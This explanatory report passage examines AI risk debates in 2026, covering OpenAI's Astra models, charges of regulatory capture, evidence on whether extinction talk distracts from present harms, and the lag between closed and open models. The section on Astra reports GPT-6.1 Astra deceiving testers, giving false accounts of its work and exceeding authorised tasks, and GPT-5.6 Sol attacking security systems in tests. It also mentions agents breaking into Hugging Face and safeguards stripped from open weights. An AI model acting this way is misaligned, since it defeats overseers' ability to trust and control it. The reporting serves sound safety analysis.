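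OpenAI's account of Astra is the most detailed. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed it. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

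- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

In one assessment, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI feared that criminals would use the model and that the model would attack something without being asked. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI would still give the advanced functions only to a group of testers at first, and then to more defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies protecting critical infrastructure, which OpenAI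 declined to name.

OpenAI also tested whether models would go after surrounding security systems when they could not solve their assigned tasks. With its safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of simulated tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet, but it ran these tests itself. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI's tests found that the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved the release.

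These are small versions of the problem that people who fear loss of control have in mind, and GPT-6.1 is the clearest case of a company withholding a model because of it. OpenAI did not claim that GPT-6.1 might escape and end humanity. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. A model that lies about its work is also a bad product, so ordinary quality control may have been enough to justify withholding it.

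### The charge of self-interest

Several well-known people say that fear of AI helps the companies spreading it. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* quotes Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, telling the Australian Financial Review in 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, made a milder claim in the same article. He thought that people who sincerely feared AI might be accidentally helping big companies, because only large firms can afford to comply with heavy regulation.

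This is usually called regulatory capture, meaning that regulated companies bend the rules to suit themselves. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025), Nvidia accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", which it said would make AI less safe and less democratic. Amodei had just called the idea that he wanted to control the industry an "outrageous lie".

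*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, thinks Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet, and so gets rid of start-ups and open models that might compete with it. He compares an AI regulator to the American offices that issue driving licences, which are notorious for their queues. He says models would wait for approval while China adopted no such constraints.

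Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a different complaint in June 2026, after the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's latest models. He wrote that Amodei's "ridiculous fear-mongering" had finally paid off and that people reap what they sow, implying that the warnings had damaged Anthropic itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, also says that Anthropic fed public anxiety by first claiming that Mythos was too dangerous to release. It argues that rivals were already closing the gap, so nothing about the model justified exceptional export controls.

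The Financial Times tried to measure how much Anthropic talks about danger. Its reporters made lists of words such as "harmful", "dangerous" and "misaligned", then counted them in official statements, social media posts and articles by each company or its chief executive. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), which republished the analysis, gives these results for the first part of 2026:

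| Measure | Anthropic and Amodei | OpenAI and Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Words about risk, regulation or restrictions, per 1,000 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Uses of "risk" | 336 | 30 |
| Uses of "safeguard" | 121 | 33 |
| Uses of "vulnerability" | 128 | 10 |

The rates per 1,000 words are more informative than the totals, which also depend on how much each company published. The eightfold difference shows that Anthropic wrote more about risk and regulation, but the word lists cover far more than extinction. Some of the words may also describe the product, since "vulnerability" is the ordinary technical word for a security flaw and Anthropic was offering a model that found such flaws.

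The count is weak evidence about motive. The Financial Times found that Anthropic's use of such language had roughly halved since the same period in 2023, while its products were becoming popular. If frightening people sold software, Anthropic had reason to keep doing it. But a start-up that needs attention and a large company preparing to go public may benefit from different messages, so the decline doesn't rule out advertising as a motive. The count also ended in June, before OpenAI published its own warnings about Astra.

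Altman himself has made this charge against Anthropic. Asked about Mythos on a podcast in April, he said it was "clearly incredible marketing" to announce that you had built a bomb and were about to drop it. Four months later he explained why his own company had paused some work on a model with potentially critical hacking abilities. The later announcement shows that a company can make such a statement for reasons other than publicity, though it doesn't prove that he was wrong about Anthropic.

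A stronger commercial argument, which holds even if the warnings are true, is that companies can sell restricted access. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million tokens the model produced, although the company set aside up to $100 million in free credits. Fortune reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new head of revenue. When a company restricts a model it believes is dangerous, the danger also raises demand for the restricted version among banks and governments that need to defend themselves.

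### Motives, interests and costs

A selfish motive doesn't make a warning false. Whatever OpenAI hoped to earn from saying that Astra could break out of a hardened browser, other people can check the claim without deciding whether OpenAI is honest. Some of the support for such warnings also comes from companies that release their models openly. Z.ai gives its weights away, so it has a reason to play down their danger, yet it delayed GLM-5.3 over hacking risks. The delay wasn't wholly against its interest, because in the same announcement Z.ai advertised that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws.

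Motive still matters when outsiders can't check a claim. If Anthropic says a model it won't show anyone is dangerous, people have little to go on except the company's word, and it makes sense to discount that word when the company profits from being believed. The remedy is to let independent testers examine the model, which is easier than working out Amodei's motives.

Several of the accusers have commercial interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips, and LeCun has founded a company that is developing an alternative to language models. Ng founded a fund that invests in AI start-ups, which benefit from cheap open models, and his education company publishes The Batch. The EFF sells no models, so the same commercial rivalry can't explain its criticism of the Mythos announcement, though that criticism might still be mistaken.

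Closed companies also sometimes warn about open rivals when it is commercially convenient. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI signed the letter defending open weights. On 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. GLM-5.3 could be both a competing product and a real danger.

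Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that many rules it has supported exempt firms below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) adds that Amodei wants rules to limit the power of frontier companies while leaving room for open models. This is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but a weaker one to Ng and Nvidia, because the open models that threaten Anthropic's sales come from large developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai. An exemption for small firms or weak models would not cover Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example.

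Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, accepts that big restaurant chains probably find safety rules easier to meet than small restaurants do, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but not how many companies would compete in frontier AI, where training costs already keep most companies out.

Another reply is that the companies have given up money. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some model work, while Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies expected to sell shares to the public, so a pause could put OpenAI behind as it prepared to do so. OpenAI halted certain training runs for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, held back larger runs until 28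 August, and then scrapped GPT-6.1.

Warnings can also cost a company money. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) observed that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their best models, so government restrictions could limit their growth. If Anthropic's warnings helped bring about the June ban, they were poor advertising, but people disagree about whether they did. LeCun blames Anthropic for saying too much about danger, while Sacks says the government acted because a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards and Anthropic had played the problem down.

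The pauses also cost OpenAI less than it first appears. It replaced GPT-6.1 within two months, and according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it was by then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Releasing a model that overstepped its instructions, weeks after a public break-in, might have cost more in lost customers than shelving it did. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI took its models' behaviour seriously, but they can't show whether it was worried about extinction or another scandal.

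### Telling sincerity from strategy

Private records would be the best evidence of a company's reasons, since people have less reason to misrepresent their motives in messages they don't expect to be published. Sutskever's 2016 email is evidence of this kind for OpenAI's early years. For Mythos, the useful documents would date from the weeks before the announcement. Arguments among Anthropic's staff about hackers and how long banks would need to repair their systems would support the public reason, while plans to create scarcity or raise prices would count against it. Most likely there were some of both, so it would help to know which came up first.

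Without such records, outsiders can best judge what a company believes from decisions in which safety and profit conflict. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from private weights, so keeping them private is almost no evidence of their beliefs. Z.ai's delay is better evidence because the company's standing with programmers depends on publishing, though it gave up little by waiting two weeks. Withdrawing a profitable model after finding a danger that nobody outside the company had noticed would be much stronger evidence.

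A company's reasons are also more convincing if it sets its rules before it knows whom they will hurt. OpenAI defined the Critical level before Astra reached it, so it couldn't choose the threshold to suit the launch. But OpenAI itself judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. That judgement would be more convincing if an outside body could block the release, provided the company accepted a refusal even when its rivals didn't face one.

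Old models provide another test of these reasons that can be applied now. Open models overtook GPT-4 long ago, so publishing its weights would add little risk, and fear of misuse no longer explains keeping them private. OpenAI might have other reasons, such as hiding methods it still uses, but those would be commercial. The same question will arise for Mythos Preview when an open model matches it, which some people think GLM-5.3 has nearly done.

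The charge of regulatory capture is the easiest to check, because it concerns the text of proposed laws. If a law tested what a model could help people do once its safeguards were removed, harmless open models would pass, and developers of dangerous closed models would have to answer for their security. No open model, even a harmless one, could pass a test that required developers to monitor users and cut them off. Anthropic says it wants the kind of outcome the first test would produce, with room for open weights, and this could be checked against the details of a draft law it supported.

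## Whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harms

The distraction argument is a causal claim, so researchers can test it. The best tests so far concern public opinion, and they mostly count against the argument. But many critics worry more about how governments, foundations and researchers spend their time and money, and the evidence on that is much poorer.

### Experiments with headlines

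Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe three experiments from 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

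Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three outcomes:

- **Capability:** how likely they thought it was that AI would cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely they thought it was to happen within ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant it would be if it did happen.

The February experiment, with 3,000 Americans, used the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood and impact separately. In June they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions. No one took part in more than one experiment.

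They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose one after seeing the results. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and a result usually counts as significant if it is below 0.05. With 69 tests, a few will fall below that by luck, so they also report P values adjusted for the number of tests.

The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. A P value of 0.00 is one that rounds to zero.

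| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
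| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people take extinction more seriously. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. Most rose slightly, although only the February rise survives the adjustment. In the June experiment, people also rated immediate risks higher than existential ones on capability and likelihood, and about the same on impact.

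The exception is May's 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate risks, which narrowly misses significance after adjustment. It matters because impact is the outcome closest to what Jecker and colleagues feared, that present harms would come to seem trivial. The fall did not recur in June. The June estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, calculated from the reported P value, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

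The June experiment is more reliable because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one picked at random. Still, the May and June results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half the May participants were British, and the June experiment, which was all-American, could not have found an effect specific to British readers. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title.

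This design would miss some kinds of distraction. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, whereas the critics are concerned about months of coverage. The control group had also lived through 2023. If that year's warnings had already reduced people's concern about bias, they would have done so in all four groups, and comparing the groups would not show the effect.

The rating questions also didn't make anyone choose between subjects, as a minister or a grant-maker has to. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank outcomes in the February and May experiments, but their article concentrates on the ratings. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people dismiss present harms, but they offer little evidence about whether extinction crowds those harms out of a summit agenda.

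### Newspapers, searches and campaigns

Newspapers have limited space, so extinction stories could push out others. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 articles, from 27 countries, that reported a negative effect of AI, and to sort those effects into categories.

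Societal risks, mainly economic harm and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the newspaper articles, risks to legal rights in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.24%. Bias and discrimination, which the researchers counted as a legal risk, appeared in 13%, nearly twice as many as existential risks. Environmental damage appeared in the fewest, 1.86%. Calo had complained that companies would rather not discuss environmental damage, but the low figure doesn't show that stories about extinction displaced coverage of it.

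The counts average over almost three years, so they could hide a few weeks in mid-2023 when extinction led the news, and they treat a front-page story and a short item alike. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls, so they probably missed many from subscription newspapers. GPT-4o's sorting agreed only moderately with that of human coders. Even so, these errors could not explain the gap between 7% and 50%.

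Campaigners have found it hard to motivate people with warnings about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and from each set picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

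This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether hearing about extinction makes a person care less about jobs. Each theme's score also depends on the wording of only three messages. But the results do suggest that extinction competes weakly for public attention. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy groups that want rules against catastrophic risks. They advise starting with jobs and children, then using the resulting laws, such as mandatory testing and independent audits, against larger dangers as well. If that works, concern about present harms would help efforts to prevent extinction rather than compete with them.

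Search data support the same conclusion. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out in May 2023 and otherwise stayed very low, even during the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot.

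In a 2023 analysis that Swoboda and colleagues cite, Erich Grunewald looked at searches in more detail, comparing the months before and after extinction became news. Interest in algorithmic bias rose by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure normally varies), and interest in AI ethics rose by a whole one. These rises could reflect the growing interest in AI after ChatGPT, so he also estimated the effect of extinction searches on other topics, holding general interest in AI constant.

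For most topics, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction was associated with a rise of 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias, and 0.4 for Emily Bender, and with a fall of 0.3 for copyright and 0.1 for AI ethics. Grunewald treats copyright as a possible exception, but his interval for AI ethics is also entirely below zero. He gives the model little weight because it assumes that nothing else drives both sets of searches. He also discloses that he works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction.

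He found that critics such as Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster once extinction was in the news. One reason may be that journalists covering the warnings wanted someone to dispute the warnings. However, attention to a critic is not quite the same as attention to the harm she studies. A bias researcher who spends her interviews rebutting claims about superintelligence might reasonably feel distracted.

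### Laws and public bodies

Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public ranks an issue low, as it does AI, officials and organised interests largely decide what happens. Crowding out would therefore matter most in government.

Narayanan doubts that concern about extinction has crowded out concern about present harms in policy lobbying either. When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared in April 2025, he wrote publicly that "I was wrong about the distraction argument" and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for policies. In his view, people working on extinction and people working on present harms had often helped each other in Washington, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. His main example was President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

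Grunewald relied on the same order, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". In the same months members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. He cites the British summit as evidence on the other side. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international bodies were better placed to deal with the rest. Grunewald's evidence stops in late 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order, a joint achievement of the coalitions, on his first day back in office.

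At first sight, later decisions seem to give present harms lower priority than extinction risk. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both. Its main protection against bias is a set of duties for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess claims for benefits. Separate rules for general-purpose models require developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce dangers including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed those for hiring and benefits until December 2027. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on time, in August 2026.

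The official reasons for the delay had nothing to do with extinction. The European Commission, which proposed it in November 2025, said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and presented the change as a way to reduce costs for business. Companies including Airbus and ASML had asked that July for a two-year pause on both sets of duties, but they got one only for the high-risk rules. The simpler explanation for this difference is that developers of general-purpose models already had an official code of practice to follow, though the difference might instead reflect greater official worry about the most powerful models. The rules for those developers also cover more than catastrophe, since they require a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The first parts of the Act to apply, in February 2025, were bans on practices such as social scoring.

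The critics' best example is Britain, where the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement did not mention extinction, however. The serious risks it listed were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the last two are present harms. The government presented the change as good for national security and economic growth.

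Diplomacy may also have played a part, since the Trump administration had just taken office and was hostile to work on bias, but this is a guess about motive. A critic could still say that an institute that grew out of a summit on extreme risks was always likely to drop bias first. Testing this would require the institute's budget by topic before and after the change, and the advice ministers received.

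American states show a similar contrast. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. The next year its legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a comparable bill in March 2025. By the end of that year, California and New York had adopted laws that require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) cite the California and New York laws as signs that politics has turned from harms to the public towards catastrophic risks.

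Opponents of the discrimination laws gave other reasons. Youngkin said the Virginia bill would cost jobs and investment. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's law but said he was concerned about its effect on the industry. Trump, in an executive order of December 2025, complained that the Colorado law might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. Business costs also help explain why the frontier laws had an easier time. A law on the most powerful models affects a handful of developers, while a law on discrimination affects every employer, bank and landlord that uses AI, so it draws more opposition.

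California also shows that one state can address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Its rules against discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect on 1 October 2025, two days after Governor Newsom signed the law on frontier models. Illinois's law against discriminatory AI in employment took effect the following January.

Crowding out may still have happened. Politicians give reasons for vetoing a bill, but rarely for never drafting one. Concern about extinction could have taken up a committee's time, or let legislators feel that they had dealt with AI, without appearing in any official reason. The available evidence shows that cost and ideology were enough to stop or delay several laws against bias, so concern about extinction isn't needed to explain what happened, though it may have contributed.

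Companies' own safety rules are a clearer example of a narrow list. Leading developers have frameworks setting out when they would stop or restrict a model, and Silva notes that these concentrate on biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no threshold for discrimination, so a model that treated Black applicants worse would not trigger the promised safeguards. The exceptions are Nvidia, whose framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere, whose framework includes discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. A company may deal with bias under its other policies, but laws and auditors increasingly rely on these frameworks.

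### Money

Grunewald also checked whether organisations that work on present harms had lost their funding, and found that they had not. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three. That November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grunewald acknowledges that foundations take months to decide, so these grants rule out only a sudden collapse.

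The later figures are incomplete, but they don't show a collapse either. Klein (2026), in *Top 20 Foundations Funding AI Research (Ranked by Giving)*, reports that ten foundations launched an initiative called Humanity AI in October 2025, with $500 million to spend over five years. This is only rough evidence, because the figure is a pledge and Klein writes for Granted, a company that helps people find grants. If the foundations keep the pledge, they will spend about $100 million a year, compared with the $336 million total that Müller and Spielkamp attributed to Open Philanthropy. But Humanity AI's remit is much wider than bias and fraud, so these sums don't establish which subject is better funded.

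On the other side, *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for grant seekers, describes Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as by far the largest funder of AI safety. It counts 184 grants from the funder's advanced AI fund in 2025 and 46 in the part of 2026 it covers. These counts don't show whether the dollar total rose or fell.

If Coefficient's staff had never worried about AI, they might well have spent that money on mosquito nets rather than on work on bias. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient supports, and Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, reports that in August 2026 Coefficient made its largest grant yet to the Against Malaria Foundation. The big donors to AI safety and to work on present harms also seem to be mostly different foundations. Government research budgets would be a better place to look for crowding out, because one ministry may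 really be choosing between the two subjects.

### Research papers

Academic conferences accept a limited number of papers, and researchers can write only so many, so crowding out could be visible in publication counts. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. She classed research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, and research on harms that AI does to people and groups as ethics.

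Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%, and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Ethics papers also rose nearly fourfold over the same period, from 318 to 1,213, while the conferences grew about threefold. Their share of all papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, but at the seven general conferences on machine learning and language it had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, while safety had reached 6.4%. Silva interprets this pattern as safety overshadowing ethics. It is equally possible that safety took its share from other subjects, since we don't know how fast ethics would have grown with less concern about safety.

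Silva also found that few of the safety papers were about catastrophe. Of those papers, 72% were about interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), attacks that test a model's safeguards, or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of 2,182 dealt with controlling a hostile model, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. So most of the safety research that might have displaced ethics research was not about extinction as such. A critic could answer that fear of losing control of AI inspired much of the work on interpretability and brought money to it, even when an abstract never mentions extinction. Counting abstracts can't settle whether that is true.

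Her evidence is stronger on what the growing field leaves out. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva acknowledges that some of this gap follows from her definitions, which usually put bias in language models under ethics, so she also checked the wording of abstracts regardless of category. Of 254 papers focused on race, three described racial harm in safety terms. Several of the 254 found that filters for toxic language, a safety measure, disadvantage speakers of African American English, but still presented this as ethics research.

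The models classified papers from titles and abstracts alone. A second model agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper, but most papers passed that test, so this is only moderately better than chance. The counts depend as much on the definitions as on classification errors. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition of safety and found almost as many papers in 2020–2025 on safety alone (2,874) as on ethics alone (2,959), with 609 on both.

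Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who works with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics. This separation is consistent with the fields competing for the same posts and prizes, but equally consistent with their recruiting from different places and hardly affecting each other. To show that safety drew people away from ethics, Roytburg and Miller would have had to follow individual researchers from year to year, but they analyzed the whole network at once.

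Experts don't seem to see a choice between worrying about extinction and worrying about present harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them which three areas of AI risk worried them most for the years to 2030. The most common answer was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). No single concern crowded out the rest, although a conference may still have room for only some of them.

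### What would settle the matter

A more informative experiment would use people who allocate time and money. Researchers could recruit legislative staff, civil servants and grant reviewers, and give each a fixed budget to divide among AI problems and unrelated ones such as flood defences. Half would first read a briefing on extinction, and the others an equally long one unrelated to AI. If the extinction group gave less to bias and fraud, that would be the distraction critics describe. If it instead took the money from flood defences, concern about extinction would be increasing AI spending at the expense of other problems. Researchers would need to repeat the briefings over several months to learn whether the effect grows or fades.

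An experiment of this kind would still use imaginary budgets, so somebody would also have to study real ones. Parliaments publish committee agendas, research councils publish grants, and institutes could release staff time by project. Researchers could classify these by subject from about 2021 and compare bodies that became heavily involved in the debate about extinction with similar ones that did not. For example, they might compare governments that sent ministers to the British summit with governments that were not invited, or Senate offices that took on a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy with offices that applied for one and did not get one.

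The hard part would be separating the effect of the extinction statement from that of ChatGPT, which appeared six months earlier and drew attention to every kind of AI risk at once. A before-and-after comparison can't do this, so the study needs the comparison bodies. The researchers would also have to fix their categories before counting, since Silva's total for safety differed from Roytburg and Miller's partly because they defined it differently. The distraction argument would gain real support if the bodies most exposed to talk of extinction then gave present harms less time or money than the comparison bodies did, and if the difference remained after allowing for industry lobbying and changes of government.

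## Whether withholding weights makes catastrophe less likely

Even if governments can address extinction risk and bias at once, withholding a model's weights is worthwhile only if it makes a disaster less likely. Withholding them mostly delays attackers, so its value depends on how long the delay lasts, what defenders do in that time, and how much the model would have helped an attacker. It does not prevent disasters that start with a closed model.

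### How far open models trail

Researchers measure the lag between closed and open models as the time from the release of a closed model to the release of an open one that does equally well on the same tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, put the lag at about four months in 2026.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026 and which was then the most capable open model at hacking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agrees with AISI's shorter estimate of the lag in hacking and puts the lag in overall ability at about six months.

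| Tester | What GLM-5.2 had to do | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | Longer simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | All tests together | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. It is also wider for long attacks, which are closer to what a real intruder does, than for single skills. GLM-5.2 soon lost its lead among open models. CAISI found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, beat it on ExploitBench, and Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 followed in August.

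For a single model, the lag between closed and open models is a fair estimate of how long withholding the weights delays misuse. If Anthropic had published the weights of Opus 4.6 in February, criminals would have had its hacking skills about four months earlier. Selling access may shorten the lag, because rivals can train their own models on a closed model's answers.

Whether a few months matter depends on what defenders have to do in them. Suppose defenders need T months to prepare for a new ability, counting from the day a company first has it, and open models acquire it after L months. If the company publishes its weights at once, attackers can use them against unprepared people for T months. If it withholds them, attackers have only T − L months. If the danger is about the same each month, withholding removes a fraction L/T of it. With a lag of five months, withholding removes:

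- all of the danger if defenders need five months or less;
- about a fifth of it if they need two years;
- about 4% of it if they need ten years.

Software is nearer the top of this list because programmers can often fix a flaw in days, though the fix may take much longer to reach every machine. Engineered disease is nearer the bottom. The calculation leaves out harm people do with the closed model in the meantime, and it depends on defenders using the time.

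### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen partners because it feared cyberattacks. These partners used the delay to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic post.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic then compared the two models on ExploitBench, using flaws in V8, an engine inside Google Chrome. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference small enough to be chance. On one of Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of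 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never succeeded on them.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers broadly agree with it about GLM-5.3's abilities. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI's parent agency called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind the leading American systems. Irregular, a security research firm, found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of them. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. GLM-5.3 had therefore caught up with April's best closed model but still trailed the best one in September.

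People can remove the safeguards on public weights, and in Anthropic's simulated tests attackers got past GLM-5.3's between 64% and 100% of the time.

Finding the 10,000 vulnerabilities was a gain if they were repaired before August. The total doesn't show how many were, and repairs can be slow to reach users. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. An Anthropic researcher reported it, and a Claude model wrote a working attack. Linux's core developers issued a repair in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, were still working on theirs. A security researcher's scan found about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed.

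Many flaws also remain for attackers to find. In mid-October, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search Linux for flaws and got 948 working attacks that turn an ordinary user account into full control of a machine, at about $1,279 each. During the ten-day search, other people fixed more than 100 flaws of the same kind. Well-equipped defenders had evidently not found all such flaws in half a year of work, so T in the calculation above is probably longer than the lag even for software.

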